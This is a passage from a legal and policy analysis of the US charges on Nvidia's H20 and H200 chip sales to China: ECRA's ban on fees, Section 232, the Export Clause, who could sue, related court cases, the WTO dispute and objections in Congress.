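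The technical details support that view. According to the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), which is the text of Trump's proclamation, the tariff covers chips in two bands:

- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second
- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second

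The H200 falls in the first band and AMD's MI325X in the second. BIS named both chips as examples of what its new licensing policy covers.

The government's best answer is that the tariff and the licences overlap only partly. An H100 can qualify for a licence without incurring the tariff, and so could an H200 made in the United States. Some importers who do not intend to export also appear to owe the tariff. The annex to the proclamation limits the data-centre exemption to facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI, enough to power about 67,000 H200s at roughly 1.5 kilowatts a chip.

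A large bank might import 2,000 H200s for its own data centre, to screen payments for fraud. The site is far too small for the data-centre exemption, and the bank is probably too big to count as a startup. It has to pay 25 percent unless it can describe the work as research, which the annex defines broadly, or the commerce secretary exempts it. The number of importers in this position is not public.

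This helps the government only somewhat. Nvidia's sales to China incur the tariff because BIS offers case-by-case review only to chips that come through the United States. Nvidia would not have paid the tariff if it hadn't wanted a licence, so under that test the tariff would look like a fee. A judge who asked instead whether anyone had charged Nvidia for handling its application would find that no one had, and would uphold the tariff. The words "in connection with" seem to fit the first test better, but they have no obvious limit. A judge might worry that this reading would turn every tariff on an imported part into a licence fee whenever the finished product needs a licence.

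### Section 232 as authority for the tariff

Section 232 lets the president "adjust the imports" of a product only after the commerce secretary investigates and finds that those imports threaten national security. It does not apply to the 15 percent charge, because Trump did not invoke it for the H20 and chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China are not American imports.

The Supreme Court has settled that the president can charge money to adjust imports. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), it upheld fees on licences to import oil, which the president had raised to reduce the country's dependence on foreign supplies. Because the case concerned imports, it does not support charging for an export licence. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law used mainly for sanctions,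 does not authorise tariffs. It contrasted that law with Section 232, which does authorise them.

*Learning Resources* therefore makes the 25 percent charge easier for the government to defend and the 15 percent charge harder. The emergency law covers exports as well as imports, so it was an obvious fallback justification for the charge on the H20. But if the law's power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them, its power to regulate exports presumably doesn't include one either.

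The open question is whether the H200 tariff adjusts imports at all. The fees in *Algonquin* made foreign oil more expensive so that Americans would buy less of it. The H200 arrangement, by contrast, brings chips into the United States that would otherwise go directly to China. The Congressional Research Service writes that critics might describe this as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", when Section 232 authorises the reverse.

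The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) presents the tariff as a response to security concerns about imported semiconductors. According to the proclamation, the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10 percent of those it needs. The commerce secretary also found that imports of AI chips threaten national security when they do not contribute to the "buildout" of the American technology supply chain. This finding is the government's best link between the tariff and the statute. A chip that stops in the United States only for testing contributes nothing to that buildout, so it is among the imports the secretary found threatening.

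The tariff is also the first phase of a larger plan. The secretary recommended broader semiconductor tariffs after trade negotiations, with relief for companies that invest in American production. In *Transpacific Steel v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears most tariff cases, let the president adjust a Section 232 plan over time. A court might therefore judge the H200 tariff as part of the whole plan rather than ask whether it does much to reduce imports by itself.

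The timing and scope of the tariff make that defence less convincing. Trump announced the 25 percent charge on 8 December 2025, two weeks before the commerce secretary sent him the report that supposedly justified it. Section 232 requires the government to publish the report but sets no deadline, and the Congressional Research Service could not find a public copy in March 2026. The tariff exempts most of the imports on which the country depends and applies to chips that are about to be exported.

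Whether the charge is lawful depends largely on how closely judges examine it. They have traditionally given presidents some latitude under tariff statutes. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), however, the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to agencies, and the Congressional Research Service notes that this decision may call the traditional approach into question.

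In a more recent case, judges rejected a tariff imposed under a statute that clearly permits tariffs. After *Learning Resources*, Trump imposed a 10 percent surcharge on imports under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which concerns balance-of-payments problems. *US Trade Court Strikes Down Section 122 Tariffs* (Allen, Dvoretzky and colleagues, 2026) reports that a divided panel of the Court of International Trade found that he had exceeded his authority, but limited the relief to three importers. Law360's *Temporary Tariffs Exceeded Trump's Power, Fed. Circ. Told* reports that two businesses have urged the Federal Circuit to uphold the ruling. The case does not concern chips, and Section 232 applies under different conditions, but opponents of the H200 tariff would similarly argue that the president used a real tariff power for a problem it does not cover.

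### Congress's power to tax

The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. An agency can collect money only with authorisation from Congress, and courts read that authorisation narrowly when the money looks like general revenue.

The main precedent is *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974). Under a statute that lets agencies charge for their services, the Federal Communications Commission had charged cable companies an annual fee for each subscriber to recover the cost of regulating them. The Supreme Court read the statute to allow charges only for the value a company receives from the agency, because a charge that also paid for benefits to the public would look like a tax.

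The 15 percent charge is far outside that limit. Nvidia's forecast for a single quarter of H20 sales implied a payment of at least $300 million, while Congress gave BIS about $190 million to run the agency for the entire 2025 fiscal year. The charge could not have been a way to recover the cost of reviewing a few licence applications. The government has not identified any statute that authorised it.

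The government could call the payment voluntary, since anyone may make a gift to the Treasury. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, expected Nvidia and AMD not to sue because they had "agreed" to the deal. In Tax Notes' *The Nvidia Deal and Taxing Exports*, contributing editor Joseph Thorndike rejects the idea that the payment was voluntary, because a company that refused to pay the 15 percent would lose the sale.

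A government lawyer could also object that opponents call the charge a "fee" when they rely on ECRA and a "tax" when they rely on the Constitution, although the Court treated the two as opposites in *National Cable*. But this objection would help the government little, because ECRA forbids the payment if it is a fee, and Congress never authorised it if it is a tax. The word "fee" in ECRA may also have its everyday meaning of any payment that officials demand.

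The objection to the 25 percent charge depends almost entirely on Section 232. If that section covers the tariff, Congress has authorised it, and the Court in *Algonquin* rejected the argument that Section 232 gave the president too much power. If it does not, the president has imposed a tax on his own authority, and *National Cable* becomes relevant again.

### What the Export Clause forbids

Under the Export Clause, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The clause limits Congress as well as the president, so Congress could repeal ECRA's ban on fees, rewrite Section 232 or pass a new tax, but it could not authorise a charge that violates the clause.

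Thorndike traces the clause to the southern states, which produced most of the new country's exports. They feared that a tax on their crops would cost them heavily and could become an indirect attack on slavery. The drafters considered banning taxes on only some exports, but chose a complete ban to reassure the South.

The Supreme Court has interpreted the clause broadly, applying it to taxes that were not on the exported goods themselves. In *Fairbank v. United States* (1901), it struck down a stamp tax on bills of lading, the shipping documents that accompany cargo, because exports must be free of any tax that "directly burdens the exportation". In *Thames & Mersey Marine Insurance v. United States* (1915), it struck down a stamp tax on insurance policies for export shipments because insurance was an integral part of exporting.

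In *United States v. IBM* (1996), the government asked the Court to abandon *Thames & Mersey*. The tax applied to premiums paid to foreign insurers and did not single out exports, but the Court held that the government could not collect it on insurance for goods on their way abroad. Erik Jensen, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, told Fortune that tax lawyers were surprised the Court took up such cases in the 1990s, because it had not heard one for about 70 years.

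The clause allows the government to collect general taxes from exporters, as long as it doesn't tax goods in the course of export or because someone intends to export them. In 1918, for example, the Court upheld the ordinary income tax on a company that was "chiefly engaged" in exporting.

The government may also charge exporters for a service, and *United States v. U.S. Shoe* (1998) is the leading case on telling such a user fee from a tax. Exporters had to pay 0.125 percent of the value of their cargo towards the upkeep of harbours. The Court held unanimously that this was a tax, because the value of a cargo does not reliably reflect how much a ship uses a harbour. For example, a ship carrying watches needs the same depth of channel as one carrying an equal weight of gravel.

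In *Trafigura Trading v. United States* (2022), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the same reasoning and held that a charge on each barrel of exported crude oil was an unconstitutional tax. The charge paid for a fund to deal with oil spills. According to Dong, the court asked whether the amount depended on the quantity or value of the exports, and how closely the charge was connected with services the government provided. A charge that rises with the value of the goods is probably a tax. Jensen gives the example of a docking fee at a government port, which is a user fee because the shipowner pays for the use of the dock.

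### Applying the test to an H200

Suppose Nvidia gets two licences, one for 100 H200s and one for 10,000. At $27,000 a chip, and if customs officers accept that price as the value, the tariffs are:

- 100 chips: 100 × $27,000 × 25% = $675,000
- 10,000 chips: 10,000 × $27,000 × 25% = $67.5 million

BIS may need longer to review the bigger sale, but not a hundred times as long. The laboratory test does not explain the difference either, because an independent company performs it for a separate fee. The 25 percent tariff rate is also 200 times the rate the Court struck down in *U.S. Shoe*. The charge is therefore not a user fee, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration does not appear to have claimed that it is.

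The harder issue is whether an import tariff can be a tax on exports. Importers often pay duty on goods they later send abroad, and that does not turn every tariff into an export tax. The government can add that importers such as the bank above seem to owe the same 25 percent on chips that never leave the country, while an H200 made in America could go to China without any tariff. On this view, the tariff taxes imports of certain chips, and Nvidia's exports are one of the uses that Trump chose not to exempt.

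But an H200 bound for China enters the United States only so that it can be re-exported. Two identical chips could arrive on the same plane, and the importer would pay no tariff on the one for a huge data centre in Texas but 25 percent on the one for Shanghai. In 2025, before the tariff existed, Eric Talley, a law professor at Columbia, told Fortune that a government could tax all producers equally and then subsidise those who sell at home, with the same net effect as a tax on exports. Trump's exemptions for domestic use work much like that subsidy.

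An importer who sends goods abroad again can normally reclaim nearly all the duty through a refund known as drawback. With drawback, the tariff would have raised almost no money from the chips bound for China, but Trump ruled it out in the proclamation. The tariff therefore falls in full on goods that Americans will never use. Trump also ruled out drawback for his tariffs on steel and aluminium, so the exclusion does not prove that he designed this tariff to tax exports.

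Companies may also be able to avoid the tariff legally. It applies to goods "entered for consumption", and customs law ordinarily lets a company hold goods in a foreign trade zone, a secure site inside the country, and then export them without entering them for consumption. If BIS accepted tests done in such a zone, Nvidia could perhaps export the chips without paying the tariff. Outsiders can't tell whether BIS accepts such tests. If officials insist on a taxable entry for chips that are only passing through, they strengthen the opponents' argument.

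*Fairbank* and *Thames & Mersey* give a judge good reason to strike down the tariff as it applies to chips for China, because in both cases the Court looked beyond what Congress had formally taxed. But neither case involved an import duty, so a judge could uphold the tariff without contradicting them.

### Applying the test to an H20

At first, the charge on H20 sales looks more like an export tax than a fee for a service. Nvidia would owe $150,000 on $1 million of sales regardless of how much work BIS had done, and that amount doesn't correspond to any government service. Jensen told Fortune that he could not see what to call the charge other than a tax. In a September 2025 letter, members of Congress cited the Export Clause in objecting to the deal (Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez, 2025).

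However, the clause protects articles "exported from any State". An H20 shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in China never enters an American state, and under BIS's regulations that shipment is a reexport, not an export. Dong acknowledges that some cases suggest the clause covers only goods shipped from the United States, though the Supreme Court has not directly decided the point. Opponents of the charge could argue that Nvidia, a Californian company, sells the chip and that the charge applies to its revenue, but the clause's text concerns where the article comes from.

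The switch to a tariff therefore solved one legal problem but created another. Section 232 applies to imports, so the government had to route the H200s through the United States. Nvidia must then export them from a state, which makes the Export Clause a much more serious obstacle than it was for the H20.

Talley also suggested a defence that would cover both chips. The government may ban exports on national security grounds, and economically a ban is like a tax of "infinity percent", so a charge of 15 percent is the milder measure. The economics is sensible, but the Constitution allows Congress to ban an export and not to tax one, even at a low rate. The southern delegates wanted to keep the government from raising money from their trade, and a ban raises no money.

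### New claims from Congress

No court decision or official legal opinion on either charge appears to have become public since March 2026, but members of Congress have made new claims about both. On 12 November, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees, called the tariff a disguised "unconstitutional export tax" in a letter on the website of the Senate Finance Committee (2026). They asked the Commerce Department to preserve its records, including the Section 232 report it had "allegedly transmitted" to Trump. That wording suggests the report was still unpublished almost 11 months after Trump received it.

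Wyden and Neal also argued that Congress wrote Section 232 to let presidents act against dangerous imports, but Trump used it to help a dangerous export go ahead. This argument is politically effective but may not persuade a court, because BIS decided under ECRA that the sales could proceed, and judges rarely second-guess the executive on what threatens national security. The narrower argument, that the tariff does nothing about the dependence on imports that supposedly justified it, avoids that difficulty.

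The other claim is that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, considered the government's share of H20 sales illegal. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made this claim after congressional investigators interviewed Teter behind closed doors on 2 December (EconoTimes, *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal*, 2026). Palmer (2026), in *Trump Hit With Explosive Claim After Secret Testimony*, quotes Meeks as saying that Trump then "designed a way to get around the Constitution" for the H200. Meeks also said that Trump had first asked for 50 percent and that Huang had bargained him down to 25.

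This is a political opponent's summary of private testimony, and a company lawyer's opinion does not make a payment illegal. But if documents confirmed the summary, they would weaken the government's claim that the tariff and the licences are separate, because it would be hard to argue that a president who negotiated the rate with one exporter was responding to a report on the country's dependence on foreign chips.

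### Why Dong and the Congressional Research Service differ

Dong calls both charges illegal, but is more cautious about the Export Clause than about the other grounds, writing only that the charges "may" violate it. The Congressional Research Service focuses on the 25 percent charge and describes its legality as "debatable" under Section 232 and ECRA and "uncertain" under the Export Clause. They differ partly because Dong wants somebody to sue, while the Congressional Research Service sets out arguments for members of Congress who disagree with one another.

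Dong and the Congressional Research Service agree on most of the facts but disagree about how far a judge would look beyond the tariff's form. Dong relies on the Supreme Court's statement that a tax's "practical operation" matters more than its label. In practice, Nvidia pays a quarter of the chips' value and can then sell them to China. The Congressional Research Service gives the form more weight because the tariff has its own statute, its own findings and at least some possible domestic payers. Dong wrote three weeks before *Learning Resources*, in which the Court confirmed that Section 232 authorises duties.

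Dong's confidence seems justified for the 15 percent charge, if the government did make payment a condition of the licence. No statute authorised the charge and one appears to forbid it. The legality of the 25 percent charge is better described as "unsettled". The government has a respectable argument on each point, but it would lose if an opponent with the right to sue won on any one of them.

The administration could design a charge that is easier to defend. A flat fee that covered the cost of reviewing each application would probably satisfy the Export Clause, but Congress would have to repeal ECRA's ban on fees first, and the fee would bring in very little. A tariff on every imported H200, whatever its destination, would look much more like an ordinary import duty, but it would also make American data centres pay 25 percent more for chips that the administration wants them to buy.

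## Who can challenge the controls, and where

American courts rule on a government measure only when someone with the right to sue brings a case. The companies that would pay the charges on chip sales have the clearest right to challenge them, but they also want the licences, so they may not sue. The charges could therefore last for years even if they are illegal. For companies that object to the controls themselves, ECRA rules out most of the usual ways to challenge them in court.

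### What ECRA leaves to the courts

Companies normally challenge a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law that lets judges strike down decisions that are unlawful, unreasonable or badly explained. ECRA exempts BIS's work from this review (50 U.S.C. § 4821), so a chip designer can't ask a court to overturn a performance threshold on the grounds that BIS ignored evidence or gave poor reasons for it.

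Courts can still hear constitutional claims unless Congress has clearly barred them by statute. The Supreme Court set this rule in *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a case brought by a man the CIA had dismissed after he said he was gay. Dong relies on it to argue that a court could hear the claim that the charges usurp Congress's power to tax.

A plaintiff can also claim that BIS acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers, but has to show that the agency broke a specific, clear and mandatory command in the statute. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected two such claims against BIS in July 2022. In one, FedEx objected to BIS's view that a carrier is liable for transporting an illegal export even if it doesn't know what is in the package. FedEx argued that nobody can aid an offence without knowing about it. The court found nothing in ECRA that clearly required knowledge for a civil penalty.

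The other claim came from Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that BIS had put on the Entity List over alleged forced labour. It argued that BIS could list foreign companies only for threats to national security and foreign policy, and that forced labour threatened neither. The court refused to suspend the listing because ECRA names protecting human rights as an aim of foreign policy.

Neither company could point to words that forbade what BIS had done. Dong argues that the bar on licence fees is different because "no fee may be charged" is a direct command. But if lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether that command covers a tariff or a share of revenue, a judge may conclude that it isn't clear enough.

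The Supreme Court has since made *ultra vires* claims harder. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), it compared them to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate last-minute long throw in American football. It also said they are unavailable where a statute sets up its own scheme for review and rules out any other. The government would probably argue that ECRA does this, but a plaintiff could answer that ECRA has no scheme for court review of licensing.

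These limits matter less for the 25 percent tariff on the H200, because Trump imposed it under Section 232. Importers still need standing, but they can challenge the tariff at the Court of International Trade in New York, generally within two years of the disputed payment.

### Plaintiffs harmed by the licences

To have standing in a federal court, a plaintiff must show that it has suffered a concrete injury or soon will, that the challenged measure causes the injury, and that a ruling in its favour would probably help. Dong argues that many companies can meet this test. Trump's remarks suggest that he would not have allowed the sales without the payments, so on Dong's theory a company harmed by the licences can trace its harm to the illegal charge.

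| Possible plaintiff | Claimed harm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chip designers, such as Huawei and Cambricon | Nvidia takes their customers or forces down their prices | Huawei can probably sell every chip it makes |
| Cloud companies, such as Oracle and Amazon Web Services | Chinese customers buy chips instead of renting them | Other customers may rent the same capacity |
| AI developers, such as OpenAI and Mistral | Chinese competitors build better models and win customers | The licensed chips are a small part of China's supply, and good models depend on much else |
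| Buyers of Nvidia's chips outside China | Higher prices or longer waits | Nvidia must certify that its sales to China do not delay American orders, so an American buyer has to show that the certificate is wrong |
| Other customers of the manufacturer TSMC, such as Apple and Qualcomm | Less factory capacity for their own chips | Nvidia might have used the capacity for other chips anyway |

Courts can be lenient about injuries like these when deciding who may sue. Dong cites a ruling that let oil companies challenge a federal rule helping biofuel producers, although the two groups sold different products. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge California's vehicle emission standards because it was common sense that they would sell more fuel without the standards.

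It is much less clear that a ruling would help these plaintiffs. If a judge struck down only the charge, BIS could keep granting licences and Nvidia could sell the same chips to China at a lower price, which would leave Huawei worse off than before the ruling. To benefit, the plaintiffs would need the judge to cancel the licences too, and ECRA protects licensing from review more strongly than any other part of BIS's work.

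Their best reply comes from *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), in which the Supreme Court held that people harmed by an agency's decision can challenge its legal basis even if the agency might reach the same result again for a lawful reason. By that reasoning, Huawei would not have to prove that BIS would refuse the licences the second time. But the statute in *Akins* expressly allowed people to sue, while ECRA does the opposite.

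Events since Dong wrote in January 2026 have weakened these claims further. Nvidia has stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, so a plaintiff seeking to prevent future harm would have to show that the sales are likely to resume. Since November the remote-access rule has restricted what cloud companies abroad can rent to Chinese customers, so a company that lost those customers would struggle to prove that the H200 licences were the reason.

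### Plaintiffs harmed by the charge

An importer that has paid the tariff has a concrete injury that a refund would remedy. Plaintiffs in Export Clause cases have usually paid the charge they challenged. United States Shoe and Trafigura had paid charges as exporters, and IBM had paid the tax on its insurance.

Nvidia keeps at least three-quarters of each chip's price after the tariff, and it could lose that income by suing. The Congressional Research Service points out that if Nvidia sued and won, the government could refuse the export licences, and Nvidia would get nothing from those sales. By contrast, Costco didn't need the government's permission to sell its goods when it sued in 2025 over tariffs imposed under the emergency powers law.

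Now that sales have stopped, Nvidia has less to lose on the H200 and could claim a refund of whatever it has paid. But it still needs BIS's approval to sell chips in dozens of other countries, which gives it a strong reason to stay on good terms with the agency. There may be no one who can sue for a refund of the 15 percent charge on the H20, because there is no public sign that anyone paid it.

A company that imports chips for its own use would be freer to sue. On its 2,000 H200s, the bank in the earlier example would owe:

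2,000 × $27,000 × 25% = $13.5 million

The bank doesn't need an export licence, so BIS couldn't punish it by refusing one. But the bank couldn't use the best arguments against the tariff, because it isn't applying for a licence or exporting anything. Even its argument under Section 232 would be weaker than Nvidia's, because a tariff on chips that stay in the country does discourage imports. The commerce secretary could also exempt the bank and refund the tariff it paid, which would probably end the case.

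Chinese buyers could sue too. In *General Motors v. Tracy* (1997), the Supreme Court let a customer challenge a tax on its supplier. But Dong thinks Alibaba, ByteDance and other buyers would almost certainly rather pay the extra cost and get the chips than sue.

States have a more unusual claim. Most of them, including California, tax a company on the share of its profits that matches their share of its sales:

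state tax = state rate × net income × (sales in the state ÷ sales everywhere)

California taxes corporate profits at 8.84 percent. The tariff could have cost Nvidia at most $600 million in the quarter to October 2026. If Nvidia's profits fell by that much and a tenth of its sales counted as Californian, the state would lose about $5.3 million in tax. Nvidia has said it may not be able to pass the H20 charge on to its customers, which supports the claim that its profits would fall.

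In *Wyoming v. Oklahoma* (1992), the Supreme Court let Wyoming sue over the coal tax revenue it lost when Oklahoma required its power plants to burn some Oklahoma coal. A tariff affects revenue from a general profits tax less directly than that requirement affected revenue from Wyoming's tax on coal mining. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Court warned that states have weaker claims to standing when a federal policy affects their revenue only indirectly.

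A judge could not easily accept both of Dong's theories, because Huawei needs to show that BIS would refuse the licences without the payment, while California's loss is clear only if BIS would have granted them for free. Dong concludes that "the path to the courthouse is clear", but the Congressional Research Service is unsure who would have standing. That caution seems justified, because the companies with a simple claim have little reason to sue and nearly everyone else would have to convince a judge of a long chain of causes.

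Members of Congress are the most vocal opponents, but they usually can't sue either. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court held that individual members had no standing to challenge a law merely because it reduced Congress's power.

### The shareholders' suit in Delaware

The only lawsuit directly about the charges appears to be one against Nvidia. *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China* (Montgomery, 2026) reports that two shareholders sued the company on 14 January 2026, the day Trump imposed the tariff. They alleged unlawful agreements with the White House and the Commerce Department, and possible conflicts of interest at Nvidia. They asked for company records about the payments, not for an order cancelling the arrangement.

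Delaware law lets shareholders inspect a company's records for a "proper purpose", such as investigating misconduct. In a 2022 case, also against Nvidia, the court required shareholders to show a credible basis for suspecting mismanagement and to explain why each category of records was essential, according to LexBlog. Delaware narrowed this right in 2025, mostly to formal documents such as board minutes and presentations. That could seriously limit shareholders here, since Trump and Huang seem to have agreed on the H20 percentage in conversation.

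If the records showed that directors had knowingly approved illegal payments, the shareholders could sue those directors on the company's behalf. The lawsuit might reveal how the government and Nvidia negotiated the charge, but the directors or their insurers would pay any damages. No ruling on the request for records appears to be public.

An Intel shareholder went further by naming the Commerce Department as a defendant in a March 2026 suit, filed in the same court, over the government's purchase of a tenth of the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US* (2026). A similar suit by Nvidia's shareholders would directly challenge the government's conduct, but they would first have to overcome its immunity from many kinds of lawsuit.

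### The Houston smuggling case

Criminal defendants don't need standing, because the government has brought them to court. People accused of smuggling can therefore raise objections to the controls that a company might never get a judge to hear.

On 8 December 2025 the U.S. government announced charges against two businessmen over a scheme to export Nvidia chips to China and other restricted places. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, a Houston company and its owner had already pleaded guilty, and investigators had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. The Wire China reports that the company was a shell through which the owner bought thousands of chips from the computer maker Lenovo. Prosecutors allege that a warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with the label of a made-up brand, "SANDKYAN",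 according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

The two businessmen, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, pleaded not guilty. The alleged scheme involved $160 million of H100s and H200s. Hours after the department announced the charges, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China.

Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) describes how the defence used the announcement. Prosecutors must give defendants evidence they hold that could help the defence. Lawyers for one of the men argued that records of Trump's discussions with Nvidia and China might prove their client's innocence. They said the duty covered Trump's own records because he controlled the Justice Department so closely.

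In early June 2026 the judge, Kenneth Hoyt, agreed and went further. He reasoned that any president and the Justice Department together form the branch of government that prosecutes. He ordered prosecutors to hand over unpublished White House material on the policy and indicated that he would dismiss the case if they did not. The department replied that the material was privileged.

Late on 15 June, the day the trial was due to begin, Hoyt withdrew his demand for the White House records and delayed the trial. He decided that prosecutors had met their obligations without the records, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). No verdict appears to be public. On 1 December EconoTimes still described the Houston charges as allegations, which suggests the case was unresolved.

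The change of policy probably does not give the men a legal defence. They needed licences in 2024 and 2025, and an exporter of H200s to China still needs one now. The company charged in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936) had a stronger argument, because the president had lifted the arms embargo before prosecutors charged it with conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia. The Supreme Court still allowed the prosecution to continue, because the embargo had been in force at the time of the alleged offence.

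To convict someone of a crime under ECRA, prosecutors must also prove that the person acted wilfully, which generally means knowing that the conduct was illegal. White House messages that the defendants had never seen could not have affected what they believed. Elly Rostoum, a former National Security Council official, made a similar point to CyberScoop, distinguishing alleged violations of the rules from a later decision to relax them.

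A jury may still wonder how dangerous the chips were if the president now allows their sale. Liz Cannon, who once supervised such prosecutions, suggested to Bloomberg Tax that the government might need a Commerce Department licensing officer to explain that Trump's comments had not changed the rules at the time. An acquittal would make the controls harder to enforce, but it wouldn't settle whether the government can legally charge for export licences, since smugglers don't pay for them.

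### Rules without prior comment

Businesses often object that BIS puts major rules into force before the public can comment. They have no obvious way to challenge this in court, because ECRA exempts BIS from both the duty to seek comments and the judicial review that would normally enforce it. Even without this exemption, BIS could rely on the Administrative Procedure Act's exception for rules that involve military or foreign affairs. The Congressional Review Act, under which GAO criticised BIS's May 2025 press release, also bars courts from reviewing agencies' compliance with it.

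A company that is refused a licence can still appeal to a senior BIS official within 45 days. This procedure does not cover regulations, but anyone may ask BIS to amend one at any time.

Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider raising concerns about the remote-access rule of November 2026 in comments or through trade associations, particularly about the 12 million TPP threshold and how BIS adds up linked sites. If BIS waits until comments close in January, it will have 29 days to read them and correct any mistakes before existing operators need licences.

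The objection is therefore mainly about fairness and the quality of the rules, and it is strongest where a rule affects past conduct. BIS's claims about the legality of earlier remote-access deals could influence how banks and suppliers treat an operator, but the operator may have no chance to dispute those claims in court unless BIS tries to penalise it.

### Companies outside the United States

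US courts presume that an act of Congress applies only inside the country unless it clearly says otherwise. ECRA is fairly clear that it applies abroad. It covers reexports and transfers within foreign countries, "whether by United States persons or by foreign persons", as the Congressional Research Service notes. The items must be "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", but ECRA largely leaves BIS to define which items those are. A foreign chipmaker could argue that a chip made in Taiwan with American software is not one of them, but it would again have to show that BIS had broken a clear command.

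In practice companies tend to settle. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay BIS $300 million for selling more than 7 million drives to Huawei. Seagate had thought its foreign-made drives fell outside the foreign direct product rule. Settling let it avoid a long dispute with the agency that controls its exports, but it also meant no court tested BIS's interpretation of the rule.

International law is less favourable to the United States. Countries generally accept that a state may regulate its own territory, citizens and companies, and sometimes foreign conduct that has serious effects at home. They agree much less on whether a state may regulate a product wherever it goes because the product was made with that state's technology.

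A Dutch court considered a similar claim in 1982, after President Reagan extended controls on Soviet gas pipeline equipment to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Sensor, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, refused to deliver seismic equipment that a French-owned customer had ordered for the Soviet Union. The court in The Hague found no basis in international law for applying the American controls to Sensor, which was a Dutch company, and ordered it to deliver. Reagan lifted the controls that November.

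Chinese law gives companies another place to sue. Under rules it issued in 2021, China's commerce ministry can forbid compliance with a foreign law it considers unjustified, and a Chinese company can sue for losses if someone complies anyway. A Chinese court can't change a BIS rule, but it could order a multinational to pay damages for obeying one. In May 2025 the ministry warned that anyone who helped to enforce Washington's guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips might be breaking Chinese law.

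### China's complaint at the World Trade Organization

Only governments can bring disputes to the World Trade Organization (WTO). China filed one against the chip controls on 12 December 2022, two months after BIS issued them. Its main argument concerns the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that governs trade in goods. Article XI forbids most restrictions on exports, including those that work through licences, but exempts "duties, taxes or other charges". The US Constitution does almost the reverse, allowing the government to ban an export but not to tax it.

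The United States relies on Article XXI, which lets a country take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The treaty lists the circumstances in which this applies, including trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, and action "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The US government argues that the words "it considers" leave the whole question to the country that invokes the exception, and that the WTO is the wrong place to discuss national security.

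WTO panels have held that they, and not only the country restricting trade, can decide whether an emergency exists. In a 2019 dispute over Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit, a panel ruled that a country facing an emergency could largely judge what was necessary, as long as it acted in good faith and its measures had a plausible connection to the emergency. The panel accepted Russia's defence. Three days before China filed its complaint, other panels applied similar reasoning to American tariffs on steel and aluminium and ruled against the United States, because they found no emergency serious enough to justify the tariffs.

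The chip controls would be easier to defend than the steel tariffs, since advanced chips have military uses and some have gone to Chinese military bodies. But most of the buyers are commercial companies, so a panel would have to decide how indirectly a sale can supply an army and still count as military supply. If the United States cited an emergency instead, China could ask why Washington was allowing H200 sales to the country that had caused the emergency. The United States could answer that it was allowing only the sales it considered safe.

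A ruling would have little immediate effect. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new members. A country that loses can therefore prevent a ruling from becoming binding by appealing it, as the United States did in the steel cases.

China could have asked for a panel 60 days after filing the complaint, but it does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. It may not want a ruling that limits the security exception, because it now has its own broad export controls on rare earths and other materials and would probably need the same exception to defend them.

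## Political objections and the role of Congress

Members of Congress usually can't challenge the chip controls in court, but they can change the law behind them. By early December 2026, Congress was close to using the annual defence bill to take back some of the decisions that ECRA leaves to the executive. Most of the pressure came from members who want fewer chips to reach China. Chipmakers want to sell more there, free-market critics object mainly to the government taking a share of the proceeds from sales, and the Chinese government objects to the controls as a whole.

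### Security objections from both parties

The main security objection to the licences is that they trade safety for money. Both parties' criticism centred on profit when Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, calling it "deeply disturbing" for financial profit to come ahead of national security. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, blamed officials as well as the company, asking why the government had let Huang increase Nvidia's profits "by putting America's national security at risk".

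The two parties object to slightly different things. Scott listed smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access from places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, all of which get around the licences. He said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Taken literally, this would end the H200 sales too, but the sales ban Scott approved the same day covers only the newer Blackwell generation.

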